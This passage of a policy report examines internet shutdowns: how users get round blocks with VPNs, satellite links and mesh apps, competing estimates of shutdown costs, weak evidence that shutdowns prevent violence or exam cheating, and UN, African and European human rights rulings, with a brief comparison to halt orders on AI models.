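CISA cannot order an AI company to stop a model or withdraw it from private customers, although members of Congress have proposed giving it power over AI firms. A company under such an order would lose revenue while the model was offline, and its customers would lose a service they had chosen. The company would therefore have much more reason to contest the order than an agency does when told to unplug a firewall.

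## How users get round shutdowns and blocks

People who lose a service to a shutdown or block can connect through a VPN or a satellite, pass messages between nearby phones, or switch to a rival service. Which of these works depends mainly on where the order takes effect.

| Method | What it needs | Service block | Shutdown | Halt order covering all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPN | A working connection, and a server elsewhere that operators have not blocked | Usually works | Fails | Fails |
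| Satellite link | A terminal, power and a clear view of the sky | Works unless the satellite company applies the block too | Works unless someone jams the signal or seizes the terminal | Fails |
| Phone-to-phone mesh | Many nearby phones with the same app | Carries messages but does not reach the blocked service | Works over short distances | Fails |
| Rival service | A substitute that is still available | Works | Fails | Works |

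### VPNs and rival platforms

When Brazil blocked X in August 2024, demand for VPNs rose 469 per cent within hours and 1,600 per cent by the next day, according to vpnMentor's *Up to 1600% VPN Demand Surge in Brazil After X Ban*. These percentages don't show how many people reached X. In TechRadar's *VPN usage soars in Brazil after the ban on X*, Proton VPN also said that Brazilians were turning to VPNs. Both companies benefit from reports of high demand, since vpnMentor runs a VPN comparison site and Proton VPN sells a VPN.

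The evidence that people moved to other platforms is better. Bluesky, a rival to X, had about 6.2 million users worldwide before Brazil blocked X and gained another 2 million within days, according to *Millions of new users flock to Bluesky* (Meyer, 2024). By 4 September the company had counted 2.6 million new users, 85 per cent of them Brazilian, according to Brazil Reports' *With X blocked, Brazilians flock to other platforms like Bluesky*. These are Bluesky's own figures, but *A Blue Start* (2025), which used data collected from the network, also found a spike in new accounts when the ban began.

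Meyer estimated that Bluesky's first 2 million sign-ups equalled about a tenth of X's Brazilian user base, so most X users did not join Bluesky immediately. AP's *Brazilians turn to new digital outlets after ban of Musk's X* (2024) reports that some went to Meta's Threads. Brazil Reports cites a consultancy's finding that Google searches for Bluesky overtook searches for "VPN". This suggests that many people preferred a substitute to risking the R$50,000 daily fine for reaching X through a VPN, although people who already had a VPN had no need to search for one.

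Nigeria's government blocked Twitter from June 2021 to January 2022. Users soon got round the block with VPNs, and most of those who joined Koo, an Indian rival, did not stay long, according to *How Language, Culture, and Geography shape Online Dialogue* (2024). A rival social network is a poor substitute if a user's friends and favourite accounts have not moved to it.

A VPN hides a request's destination, but the request still has to leave the country. During Iran's shutdown in June 2025, filters cut international traffic by about 90 per cent, yet circumvention tools helped millions of people keep some access. In January 2026 the filters let almost nothing through, and most tools failed at first. More VPNs worked once the authorities partly restored service later that month, according to user reports that Aceto and colleagues cite. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*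 (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that the number of Iranian machines visible from abroad fell by 98 per cent in January and about 99 per cent in the shutdown that began around the start of March.

Some tools are harder to block than an ordinary VPN. Tor, a network of volunteer-run relays, can disguise its traffic as more common types of internet traffic. Its Snowflake system sends traffic through thousands of temporary relays, many running in volunteers' web browsers, so censors cannot easily keep a list of addresses to block. Snowflake is much less useful against an allowlist, which permits connections only to approved addresses, because the relays' addresses are not on it.

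In January 2026, Uganda shut down the internet nationwide for about four days around its presidential election, then blocked Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger for more than nine months, according to the Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns*. A VPN could help users get round the block on those apps, but not the nationwide shutdown.

### Satellite links and jamming

Starlink's satellite service lets users bypass national operators. By January 2026, people had smuggled an estimated 50,000 terminals into Iran. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group Witness told The Independent (*How Iran is 'jamming' Starlink satellites*) that the true number was much higher, and some estimates exceed 100,000. Several people can share a terminal, but less than 1 per cent of the population could use the service during the January shutdown, according to Cybernews (*Iran claims it knocked Starlink offline,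 warns satellites are now military targets*).

Starlink terminals use GPS to help find satellites, so jamming GPS can interrupt the connection. Jammers disrupted as much as 80 per cent of Starlink traffic in Iran, according to a Forbes report cited in Business Standard's *Iran uses Russian tech to jam Starlink as protests grow under blackout* (2026). NetBlocks called the service "patchy, but still there". Alimardani thought most of the independent information leaving Iran in the first days had come through Starlink. A few thousand working terminals can be enough to get videos of a crackdown out of a country, but cannot keep 90 million people online.

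Iranian officials disagree about whether the state can control Starlink. In October 2026 Mohammad-Amin Aghamiri, who heads the secretariat of Iran's top internet policy body, claimed that Iran had been the first country to shut down Starlink deliberately. He did not explain how, and reports from January that it still worked in some places suggest he was exaggerating. The deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, warned that Starlink could end the state's control over the internet, according to Gulf News' *Starlink internet service could deal 'final nail in the coffin'*. He said the government might have to cut electricity in the next crisis.

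Governments can also target satellite terminals and their owners. Iranians face up to two years in prison for having a terminal and up to five for importing or distributing them, according to UA.News' *Iran says it will continue fight against Starlink*. An added espionage charge can carry the death penalty. Rosson and Anthonio counted 14 shutdowns of satellite internet in seven countries in 2025, up from four in 2024. In Myanmar, armed groups and the authorities closed Starlink cafés, arrested owners and confiscated equipment. Chad suddenly demanded permit fees and cut off two refugee camps for three days.

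Getting round a shutdown by satellite is easiest for people with money. In 2025 Thailand cut electricity, phone lines and internet service to parts of Myanmar near the border to stop criminal gangs from running online scams, but the cuts harmed local residents more than the gangs. According to Rosson and Anthonio, the gangs switched to Starlink and generators, and sold electricity to residents at a large markup.

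### Mesh apps and their security flaws

A mesh app passes messages from phone to phone over Bluetooth, so it works without the internet or a mobile network. Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey launched one, Bitchat, in July 2025, and protesters in Nepal were using it by September. Protos' *Nepal protests drive spike in Bitchat downloads* reports that daily downloads in Nepal exceeded an earlier peak of 12,000 in Indonesia, but its source was one of the app's developers.

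Shortly before Uganda's January 2026 election, the opposition leader Bobi Wine urged supporters to download the messaging app Bitchat in case of a shutdown. *Ugandans, Iranians turn to Dorsey's messaging app Bitchat in web crackdowns* (Varghese, Singh and Soni, 2026) cites estimates from the research firm Apptopia of more than 28,000 Ugandan downloads in the first two weeks of the year. Use in Iran more than tripled. In a country of around 50 million people, 28,000 users are too spread out to form a national network. People who had not installed the app before the shutdown would have had trouble getting it afterwards.

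Mesh messaging works best in a dense crowd and cannot cover a city or country, according to BISI's *Bitchat*. But crowds also cause congestion, especially in the simplest design, where each phone copies every message to every other phone it meets and the copies soon overload the radio channel. In Anix, a research system that uses this design, a message could take almost a day to reach 90 per cent of the network, according to Schmidheiser and Radenkovic's *Distributed Intelligent Ad Hoc Routing Agents for Communication at Protests* (2026). Their own design takes congestion into account. It sends messages through fewer phones and delivers about as many messages as the leading alternative, or slightly more. They tested it in simulations, so it might perform differently in a real protest.

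Security flaws in mesh apps can put protesters in danger. Activists in Hong Kong used one such app, Bridgefy, in 2020, and people in Myanmar downloaded it more than a million times after the 2021 coup. Researchers who analysed the app found that an attacker could track users, work out who was talking to whom, impersonate people and read private messages. According to the summary in *(In)Security of Mobile Apps in Developing Countries* (2024), an attacker could also disable the network with a "zip bomb", a small file that expands to an enormous size when a phone opens it.

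Bridgefy then adopted the encryption used by the messaging app Signal. *Strong Anonymity for Mesh Messaging* (2022) points out that this left many of the problems with metadata (who sends messages and when) unsolved, and that other researchers later found more flaws. *FoSAM* (2026) still describes Bridgefy as insecure. It also surveys Briar, which passes messages only over direct connections and so cannot use strangers' phones to extend its range.

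Bitchat is newer, and Dorsey acknowledged at its launch that nobody outside the project had reviewed its security. A researcher soon showed how an attacker could impersonate one of a user's trusted contacts. Protesters may therefore have to choose between not communicating and using an app that could expose them to the police.

### Why sudden blocks drive more evasion

People who have a circumvention tool may not use it to read censored news. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), by the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang, describes an experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing. Some of the students received 18 months of free access to a tool for bypassing censorship. Nearly half never used the tool, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites. Chen and Yang then ran quizzes that temporarily rewarded some students for reading these sites, and many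 kept reading after the rewards stopped. The students had apparently underestimated how much they would value the news. Other groups might respond differently from students at leading universities.

In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2017), Hobbs and Roberts studied people who already wanted what the government had blocked. China blocked Instagram in late September 2014, as protests grew in Hong Kong. Millions of people in mainland China used it, mostly for non-political reasons. In one day, VPN Express rose from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone apps in China, and by 30 September four of the country's 50 most popular free apps were VPNs, according to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*.

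The VPNs also opened Twitter, Facebook and other sites that China had blocked for years. Hobbs and Roberts found that more people in China joined these sites after the Instagram block, and that some users who had previously ignored politics began discussing the protests, which they call a gateway effect. ChinaFile found users crowding into an Instagram discussion forum and posting several VPN tutorials a minute, which suggests that many wanted VPNs to get back on Instagram, although the protests could have increased interest in VPNs even without the block.

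Hobbs and Roberts explain the surge mainly by habit. A sudden block interrupts something people do every day, so they all look for a way round it at once and advice spreads quickly. If a government blocks a service before it becomes popular, or makes it slightly worse each month, people have less reason to act on any particular day. Some gradually switch to a substitute, and others never form the habit. The Open Technology Fund, which finances anti-censorship tools, points out that small obstacles are often enough to keep people away from information they do not particularly want. Hobbs and Roberts did not compare the Instagram block with a gradual block of an equally popular service, so their study does not show how large the difference is.

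A crisis can also lead people to get round censorship, even without a new block. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and Roberts, 2022) found that people who got round censorship during the outbreak also read about subjects unrelated to the virus. Governments often impose blocks during crises, when people have more reason to evade them.

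### VPN bans in Jammu and Kashmir

Some governments respond to circumvention by banning the tools people use for it. On 30 November 2025 the district magistrate of Poonch, in Jammu and Kashmir, suspended VPN services for two months because police had reported a sharp rise in their use. Police warned that VPNs let people hide their location and reach blocked websites, according to BOOM's *Kashmir Authorities Block VPNs Near Line of Control*. Neighbouring Rajouri issued a similar order, and the bans eventually covered nine districts.

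The magistrates banned VPNs under section 163 of India's criminal procedure code, the successor to section 144, which officials used for internet shutdowns before 2017. An internet suspension would have required a home secretary's signature and a review committee, but these orders required neither. Section 163 is for urgent, time-limited measures based on specific facts, and a lawyer from the Internet Freedom Foundation told Scroll it was doubtful that the section could justify a district-wide VPN ban.

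VPN bans are intrusive to enforce. Network operators can detect many VPNs, but not what someone is using one for, so police in Kashmir stopped people in the street and made them unlock their phones. By January, police said they had acted against more than 100 people. Al Jazeera's *India's VPN ban in Kashmir 'adds to psychological pressure', say residents* reported that police released "genuine users" with a warning after examining their devices. The Wire's *Section 163 is a Colonial Relic* puts the number of people identified under the December and January bans at 140 to 150.

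Many people need a VPN for work, and the ban disrupted online jobs in a region with few other openings for young people, according to Article 14's *A VPN Ban, Vanishing Work* (2026). A later order in Doda district exempted VPNs that officials had authorised. This exemption might help large employers, but freelancers may find it harder to get permission.

### Evading a block and evading a halt order

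If Portugal ordered its network operators to block the translation assistant, the nurse in Lisbon could probably reach it through a VPN server in Spain, because the provider would still serve her. A sudden block on a popular assistant might lead many people to look for VPNs, as the Instagram block did.

If an AI provider obeyed a halt order covering all users, a VPN or satellite link would not help a user get round it, because the provider's servers would still reject the request. After Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers in June 2026, users could only switch to another model.

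A halt order that covered only one country would be easier to evade than one that stopped the service everywhere. If the provider cut off only users in Portugal and identified them by IP address, a user there could use a VPN to appear to be in Spain. To prevent this, the provider would have to check something that a VPN does not change, such as payment details or identity documents. These checks would make the order more effective, but the provider would have to collect more information about all its customers.

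Switching is probably easier with AI assistants than with social networks. The nurse can translate a leaflet with another company's model even if none of her friends use it, whereas someone who left Twitter for Koo lost touch with everyone who stayed. She could also run an open-weight model on her own laptop, and it would work even during a shutdown if she had downloaded it beforehand. It might translate less well, and the hospital would have to rebuild its ward software around any replacement.

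## What shutdowns cost and whether they achieve their aims

Estimates of the annual cost of shutdowns and service blocks to the world economy range from about $83 million to $19.7 billion. Much of the gap comes from differences in method. The evidence on whether shutdowns prevent violence or cheating is also weak, partly because officials tend to order them where they already expect trouble.

### The price of a three-day shutdown

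The best-known method for estimating the cost of shutdowns comes from Darrell West's *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year* (2016), published by the Brookings Institution, a US research organisation. West examined 81 shutdowns and service blocks in 19 countries between July 2015 and June 2016. For a national shutdown, he multiplied the country's annual GDP by the fraction of the year the internet was off and by the digital economy's share of GDP.

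Suppose a country with a GDP of $500 billion shuts down the internet for three days, and 5 per cent of its GDP is digital. The direct loss is:

$500 billion × 3/365 × 0.05 = about $205 million

If the digital share is 10 per cent, the loss doubles to about $411 million, so the result depends heavily on the digital share, which is hard to measure. West used Boston Consulting Group's projections of that share, which ranged from 1.5 per cent in Indonesia to 12.4 per cent in the United Kingdom.

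He then adds a multiplier for the effect on other businesses, based on a 2009 estimate that each internet job supports about 1.54 jobs elsewhere. His figure of $54.1 billion for a week-long US shutdown makes sense only if he adds about another $1.54 for every dollar lost directly. Applying the same multiplier would raise the three-day estimate from $205 million to about $520 million. But the multiplier describes the jobs an industry supports over time, and most of those workers would still be employed after three days offline.

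The formula also assumes that digital businesses lose all their output and never make it up, although a customer who cannot order shoes during a shutdown may order them afterwards. West considers his total conservative because it leaves out lost tax revenue and damage to business confidence. He may be right about long or repeated shutdowns, but his method probably overstates the cost of short ones.

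West's estimates for blocked apps are less convincing. He assumes that free online services add 0.23 per cent to GDP, a figure from a study of Google, Facebook, YouTube, Wikipedia and similar services in the United States. When Morocco blocked internet voice calls on apps such as Skype and WhatsApp in 2016, his formula treated this as the loss of all the free services in that study, at a cost of $320 million over 182 days. App blocks account for over 40 per cent of his worldwide total. An estimate of the cost of halting an AI model would have a similar problem, because the loss depends on how well its users can manage with another model.

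Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), which Facebook commissioned, starts from earlier research on how much economies grow as people use more mobile data, and scales the result up to include fixed lines. Deloitte estimates that a shutdown costs $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people in a highly connected country, $6.6 million in a moderately connected one and $0.6 million in a poorly connected one. In its three worked examples, the loss is between 0.4 and 1.9 per cent of a day's GDP. Deloitte warns that its figures may be an upper bound for very short shutdowns, since the research behind them covers longer periods.

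In December 2018 the monitoring group NetBlocks, with help from the Internet Society, launched an online calculator called COST (NetBlocks 2018). It builds on West's method and on one designed for sub-Saharan Africa. According to NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool*, a 2021 update raised the digital share for G20 countries by 10 per cent for each year since the original figures came out. If those increases compound, the share and the estimated loss as a proportion of GDP both double in a little over seven years, even if the digital economy grows more slowly.

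The Internet Society later built its own model, NetLoss, which tries to separate the damage a shutdown does from the damage done by the crisis around it. A riot can close shops and also prompt a shutdown, so a simple comparison would blame the shutdown for some of the riot's damage. The method, which the Internet Society (2025) sets out, has two stages:

1. The model predicts shutdowns from conflict, elections and earlier shutdowns in the same country.
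2. It estimates how GDP, unemployment and foreign investment vary with the predicted shutdowns, after allowing for inflation, education, age structure and urbanisation.

This works only if elections and earlier shutdowns make a new shutdown more likely without affecting the economy in any other way. That is doubtful, since an earlier shutdown may already have driven investors away.

The Internet Society illustrates its cost calculation with a ten-day shutdown in India in 2021. It multiplies ten days of GDP by an assumed effect of 0.085 per cent, and then by 35 per cent, the assumed proportion of that year's shutdowns that were national or regional rather than service blocks, which gives about $83 million. Multiplying by that proportion is odd, because the estimate for the same shutdown would double in a year when the proportion was 70 per cent.

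The methods give very different answers for the three-day shutdown in the $500 billion economy:

| Method | Estimated loss | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings, direct loss only | $205 million | The digital economy stops completely |
| Brookings, with multiplier | About $520 million | Each dollar lost costs other businesses another $1.54 |
| Deloitte | $16 million to $78 million, depending on connectivity | Losing the internet for a day undoes some of the growth that internet use brings |
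| NetLoss, with the values from the India example | About $1.2 million | The statistical link between shutdowns and GDP across countries applies to this one |

NetLoss is the most careful attempt to establish what shutdowns cause, but its results are fragile. In *Net Loss*, Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem (2024) describe an earlier version of the model, which they developed at the Internet Society using data from 92 countries. They say their estimates are correlations and do not show causation. When they checked them with another statistical method, the estimated effect on GDP was still negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

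The paper estimates that one day without internet in India loses the country $67.9 million, while the estimate from COST is $1.43 billion, 21 times as much. But a table in the paper's appendix puts the loss at about $8 billion. The text gives the effect of an extra day as 0.003 percentage points of GDP, while the appendix multiplies GDP by 0.003, which is a hundred times larger. This probably explains most of the difference between the paper's two figures.

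### Why the worldwide totals differ

In early 2026 the Internet Society estimated that shutdowns had cost the affected countries a combined $82.9 million over the previous 12 months. Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* put the cost for 2025 at $19.7 billion, almost 240 times as much.

| | Internet Society | Top10VPN |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdowns and blocks counted | 96 in 14 countries | 212 in 28 countries |
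| Hours | 23,450 | 120,095 |
| Estimated loss | $82.9 million | $19.7 billion |
| Loss per hour | About $3,500 | About $164,000 |

Top10VPN counts about five times as many shutdown hours as the Internet Society and assigns about 46 times as much loss to each hour, which roughly explains the gap between their estimates. The periods don't match exactly, because the Internet Society counts shutdowns and hours from January 2025 into early 2026.

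It has more hours partly because it counts overlapping restrictions separately. If a government cuts mobile data in a region and also blocks social media on fixed lines there, the total includes both sets of hours. Top10VPN leaves out social media blocks once they have lasted more than a year because it assumes people have moved to other platforms by then.

The higher loss per hour comes partly from COST, the tool Top10VPN uses for its estimates, and partly from which countries are in the total. Russia alone accounts for $11.9 billion, and an hour offline costs more in a large economy than in a small one.

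Top10VPN reviews VPN services, so it benefits from attention to shutdowns. The Internet Society also opposes shutdowns and has no obvious reason to understate their cost. But its total looks too low even by its own method, because it is almost the same as the loss in the example of a single ten-day shutdown in India. The true cost probably lies between the two totals, but the available methods cannot show where.

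Cost estimates are more useful for comparing shutdowns when they use the same method. Top10VPN's head of research estimated that Uganda's election shutdown in January 2026 cost $3.8 million a day and that Iran's shutdown that month cost $37.4 million a day, according to Eco-Business' *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies*. Even if both figures are too high, Iran's shutdown was probably much more expensive per day than Uganda's.

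### Harm that GDP does not measure

Before Pakistan's national day parade in March 2015, the authorities told mobile operators to switch off service within five kilometres of the parade site. West notes that this affected a major hospital and an airport. He does not report that any patient came to harm, but being unable to reach an on-call doctor for an hour may seriously harm a patient while having almost no effect on GDP.

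Other restrictions have interfered more directly with the remote monitoring of diabetic children in Russia, 911 calls from BART stations and requests for rescue after Turkey's 2023 earthquakes.

A cost estimate may include the sales that Moscow's shops lost when their bank terminals stopped working, but it does not show what happened to a customer who had no cash for food or medicine. Disruptions to aid are even harder to price. When Chad cut off satellite internet to two refugee camps for three days, the effect on national output was probably tiny because the people in the camps had little money to spend.

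GDP-based estimates give the least weight to the poorest people. Deloitte's averages work out to a loss of $2.36 per person per day in a highly connected country and six cents in a poorly connected one. The shutdown in Tigray during Ethiopia's civil war lasted about 819 days, according to Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026). People in a war zone may need the internet to find relatives or get help, and six cents a day poorly reflects that loss.

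National totals also don't show who bears the loss. Deloitte describes a disruption shortly before Mother's Day in 2016 that stopped some florists from receiving orders at one of their busiest times of year. If their customers bought flowers from a supermarket instead, GDP might hardly have changed, but the florists would still have lost income.

### Damage to websites that nobody meant to block

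Overblocking adds to these costs, but West's method, the standard formula for blocked apps, leaves it out because it estimates the value of free online services. If an operator blocks an app's IP address and cuts off a bank at the same address, the estimate excludes the bank's losses.

In 2025 Russia throttled websites that use Cloudflare, along with other Western sites, by letting only about the first 16 kilobytes of data through. Top10VPN calls this the "16 KB Curtain". Users could still connect, but most modern websites could not load. Many unrelated businesses use Cloudflare, so restricting its traffic affects far more than one service. Brazil faced the same problem when it blocked X.

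Russia's throttling affected ordinary businesses using Cloudflare in the same way whatever the authorities intended, but whether it counts as overblocking depends on their aim. If they were targeting particular sites, they also throttled a huge number of others. Top10VPN believes they wanted to isolate Russians from the global internet, which would make the breadth deliberate.

The cost is also hard to estimate. Deloitte calculates that halving internet speeds costs 0.15 per cent of a day's GDP, but warns that the loss could be greater if services become unusable. Top10VPN therefore treated the throttling as an outage of the affected platforms and estimated the cost at $3.73 billion, nearly a third of its total for Russia. It calls this figure a high-level approximation.

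### Why it is hard to tell whether shutdowns prevent violence

Governments usually say that a shutdown stops people spreading rumours or organising violence. In February 2016, officials in the Indian district of Rohtak cut mobile internet during street demonstrations "so that rumours are not spread", as West quotes them. The argument is plausible, as it was when India's government made it about Kashmir.

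But a shutdown also stops people from receiving corrections to false reports or finding out which roads are safe. Governments may need the internet too. During the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016, President Erdoğan, who had blocked social media in earlier crises, asked his supporters in an internet video call to take to the streets. Television stations rebroadcast the call, and it helped him stay in power.

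Comparing places with and without a shutdown cannot show which effect is larger. Suppose police are worried about riots in ten districts out of 100 and cut mobile data in those ten. Riots break out in four of them and in two of the other 90. Riots are much more common where mobile data is off, but the police chose those districts because they expected riots there. The shutdown prevented riots in two districts if six of the ten would have had riots without it, but caused a riot in one if only three would have.

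The same pattern appears in real data. In the countries that Tagat and colleagues studied, riots made up 10 per cent of recorded conflict events where there had been a shutdown, and 7 per cent where there had not. Reports of riots also predicted shutdowns. This is consistent with governments cutting the internet in response to unrest, but it does not show whether shutdowns reduce or increase unrest.

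Comparing the same district before and after a shutdown can mislead in the opposite direction, making the shutdown seem more effective than it was. Officials often act when violence is at its worst, and most riots die down within days even without a shutdown.

NetLoss's method is hard to apply to violence. The model uses elections to predict shutdowns, assuming that elections do not directly affect the economy. But elections do affect protests, so researchers would need something else that affects whether a shutdown happens without changing the risk of unrest. Technical faults that delayed a planned shutdown in some districts might work, if researchers could find enough cases.

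Repeated use does not show whether shutdowns work either. Tagat and colleagues found that an earlier shutdown was the strongest predictor of another one, but officials might repeat shutdowns because they work or out of habit. Governments may also copy their neighbours. Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre found that, among countries with no previous shutdown in their data, the chance of a first one in a given year was 9.5 per cent if a bordering country had had one the year before, and about 1 per cent otherwise. They point out that neighbours may also share conflicts and election cycles.

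The harms of a shutdown are likely to grow relative to its benefits the longer it lasts. Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre found that about 71 per cent of shutdowns and blocks lasted a day or less. A short shutdown might give police time to protect a threatened neighbourhood. In Sudan and Yemen, however, some outages continued long after the fighting that triggered them, when they could no longer help prevent it.

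### Examination shutdowns as a test

Exam shutdowns are a better test of whether shutdowns work, because officials set exam dates in advance, not in response to unrest. They are also common. Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre counted 17 exam-related shutdowns in 2019, 85 in 2024 and 59 in 2025. Most of the exam shutdowns from 2019 to 2025 were in Algeria, India, Iraq and Syria.

Critics doubt that internet shutdowns during exams are effective, because students can still cheat with ordinary phone calls and hidden earpieces, or over Bluetooth and local Wi-Fi. Some cheating probably does continue, but a shutdown could still prevent the largest leaks, because someone who posts the answers on a messaging app can help thousands of students, while an earpiece usually helps only one.

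Even if exam shutdowns reduce cheating, their cost falls mostly on people who are not taking the exam. Top10VPN estimates that these shutdowns cost more than $140 million in 2025, although they typically lasted only a few hours. Jordan instead blocked only messaging apps, for at most 90 minutes at a time and only on a few cell towers near exam centres. The disruption was too small for Top10VPN to include in its total. Jordan's approach makes it harder for another government to argue that it must disconnect a whole country, though it does not show that the narrower block reduced cheating.

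The next step is to measure cheating directly. Algeria used to shut down the internet for exams but appears not to have done so in 2025. If its authorities published the number of cheating cases and leaked papers for each year, researchers could see whether either rose in 2025, though they would have to allow for other changes, such as stricter searches at exam centres. Governments claim that shutdowns work and hold most of this information, so it is reasonable to expect them to produce the evidence.

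## How human rights law judges shutdowns

Human rights law requires governments to justify restrictions on communications, which is difficult when there is so little evidence that shutdowns work. The main rule, Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, protects everyone's freedom to seek, receive and impart information, including across borders. More than 170 states have joined this 1966 treaty.

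### The three-part test

Article 19(3) allows restrictions on this freedom if they pass a test, which the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) explains. The committee is a group of independent experts who monitor whether states comply with the Covenant. The test has three parts:

1. The law must provide for the restriction. It must be public and precise, and must not give officials unlimited discretion.
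2. The restriction must serve a listed aim. The aims are protecting other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health and public morals.
3. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate, which includes being the least intrusive measure that would work.

The government also has to show a "direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". The committee assesses for itself whether a restriction was necessary, and does not give governments the leeway that the European Court of Human Rights often allows.

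Suppose a man with many followers on a social network urges them to attack a migrant hostel that evening. The government could cut off the internet nationwide, block the social network, or order the company to suspend his account. All three measures would serve a listed aim, because they are meant to protect the residents, but they would fare differently on the rest of the test.

| | National blackout | Block of the social network | Suspension of the account |
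|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A general law on public order is probably too vague | The law must cover whole services as well as illegal posts | The law must ban incitement and allow suspensions |
| Connection to the threat | Almost nobody who loses service is involved | Most users are not involved | The man made the threat |
| Less intrusive options | A block or a suspension | A suspension | Deleting the posts |
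| Main harm | Residents cannot get warnings or call for help online | Users lose one way to communicate | The man cannot publish lawful posts either |
| Likely result | Fails | Passes only in exceptional cases | Probably passes if it is short |

The block might be lawful if thousands of accounts were repeating the call and the company could not suspend them quickly enough. Suspending the man's account would not automatically be lawful. The committee says restrictions should generally target specific content, so the government would have to explain why deleting his posts was not enough.

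The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (2022) reached similar conclusions about the first two orders in *Internet shutdowns*. It considers that blanket shutdowns "can never be justified" and that a government may shut down a particular communications service only as a last resort, in the most exceptional circumstances.

### What UN and African bodies have said

The Covenant binds the states that have joined it. The committee's general comment does not bind them in the same way, but courts use it to interpret the Covenant. Resolutions and reports from other UN bodies are political statements or recommendations, so a government that ignores them breaks no legal duty unless it also breaches the treaty they are based on.

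In 2016, the 47-member UN Human Rights Council passed its first resolution condemning intentional disruption of online access "in violation of international human rights law". A government that considered its own shutdowns lawful could therefore support the resolution without changing its practices. The Council addressed shutdowns again in 2018 and 2021, and in its 2021 resolution it asked the UN human rights office for the report on shutdowns.

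The UN human rights office recommends that states avoid all shutdowns. If they order one anyway, it lists six requirements:

- Clear and public law must authorise the shutdown.
- The shutdown must be necessary for a legitimate aim.
- It must be the least intrusive option, and as narrow as possible in duration, area and services.
- A court or another independent body must approve it beforehand.
- The government must tell the public and the providers in advance, and explain its legal basis, scope and duration.
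- People affected must be able to seek redress, including a ruling after the shutdown has ended.

The requirements for prior approval and advance notice go beyond the wording of Article 19(3), and few of the powers described earlier meet both. For example, a civil servant approves shutdown orders in India, and Canada's minister can keep orders secret. Advance notice is the hardest requirement to defend in an emergency because it could also warn an attacker.

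The UN human rights office also examined the reasons governments give for shutdowns. The KeepItOn coalition recorded 931 shutdowns between 2016 and 2021, and the official justification for 228 of them is unknown. A government that will not name the law it used can hardly show that the law provided for the shutdown. The office also suggests that shutdowns often fail, citing the rise in violence after many of them. This argument is less convincing, because officials tend to order shutdowns where they already expect violence.

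The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights monitors the African Charter, the continent's own human rights treaty. The commission's *Résolution sur les censures d'Internet et les élections en Afrique* (March 2024) called on states not to cut off the internet or disrupt any digital platform before, during or after elections. It also asked them to make providers tell users about disruptions. The resolution contains no exception for emergencies. It cites an earlier commission declaration that lets states block content where international law allows but has no such exception for cutting off the internet.

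The commission repeated its call in Resolution 655 in early 2026, according to Wanyama (2026), writing for the African digital policy group CIPESA. Eleven countries still had elections to come that year (Centre for Human Rights, University of Pretoria, *Centre for Human Rights welcomes resolution on elections in Africa*). Wanyama found that election disruptions had continued in 2024 and 2025 despite the first resolution, and Tanzania and Uganda later cut off the internet around elections. The commission condemned both governments but could not make them restore service.

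In a January 2026 statement, UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, called access to information an integral part of freedom of expression and urged governments to make access easier, according to UN Geneva's *UN warns of rising internet shutdowns as digital blackouts spread worldwide*. The statement created no new obligation.

### Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights

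A judgment of the European Court of Human Rights binds the losing state. The court applies Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects expression and has a test much like the Covenant's.

In June 2009 a Turkish court ordered one website blocked because its owner was accused of insulting the memory of Atatürk, the country's founder. The telecommunications directorate said it could do this only by blocking all of Google Sites, which hosted the website. The court approved the wider block the next day. Ahmet Yıldırım, who published his academic work on Google Sites, could no longer reach his own pages (European Court of Human Rights, *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey*, 2012).

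The European judges objected that the Turkish court had relied on the directorate's opinion without checking whether a less severe measure was possible, according to inimoigustegiid.ee's summary, *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey*. They unanimously found a violation of Article 10 and awarded Yıldırım €7,500, according to the case note *Ahmet Yildirim v Turkey*.

Under Turkish law, a block ended automatically if the authorities dropped the criminal case. Yıldırım told the European Court in April 2012 that he still could not reach his site, although he understood that the authorities had dropped the case 13 months earlier because they could not identify the owner of the site under investigation. Apparently nobody had applied the rule for ending the block.

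*Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015) concerned a block on YouTube that lasted from 2008 to 2010. Three legal academics who used YouTube in their work complained, although the order was not aimed at them. The court accepted that they could bring the case because YouTube was an important source of information for them and had no real equivalent. The year before, it had rejected a complaint by one of them, Yaman Akdeniz, about the blocking of two music sites. The judges thought he had plenty of other ways to find music.

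In *Yıldırım* and *Cengiz*, the court found that Turkish law did not authorise blocking an entire service to reach particular content on it. Turkey amended the law in 2015 to allow this in some circumstances, and blocked Wikipedia two years later. When a court rules that a government lacked legal authority, the government can respond by creating that authority and continuing to impose similar blocks.

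Russia lost a similar case over a shared IP address at the European Court of Human Rights, *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020). In December 2012, Russia's drug control service ordered a block on a collection of folk stories about cannabis. Vladimir Kharitonov's site on electronic publishing used the same hosting company and IP address, so his readers lost access too. Russia's Constitutional Court blamed the hosting company. According to the judgment, the government argued that it had warned the company and waited five days before acting.

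The European Court compared blocking a whole website to banning a newspaper or television station. It criticised Russian law for not requiring officials to assess the effect on other sites, get a court's approval, or notify the owners of those sites. The court ordered Russia to pay €12,000, according to Access Now's *Collateral website blocking unlawful* (2020). Voorhoof's *ECtHR* (2020) explains that the court ruled against Russia in three other blocking cases on the same day, including some where the authorities had blocked a whole website because of a single page or file.

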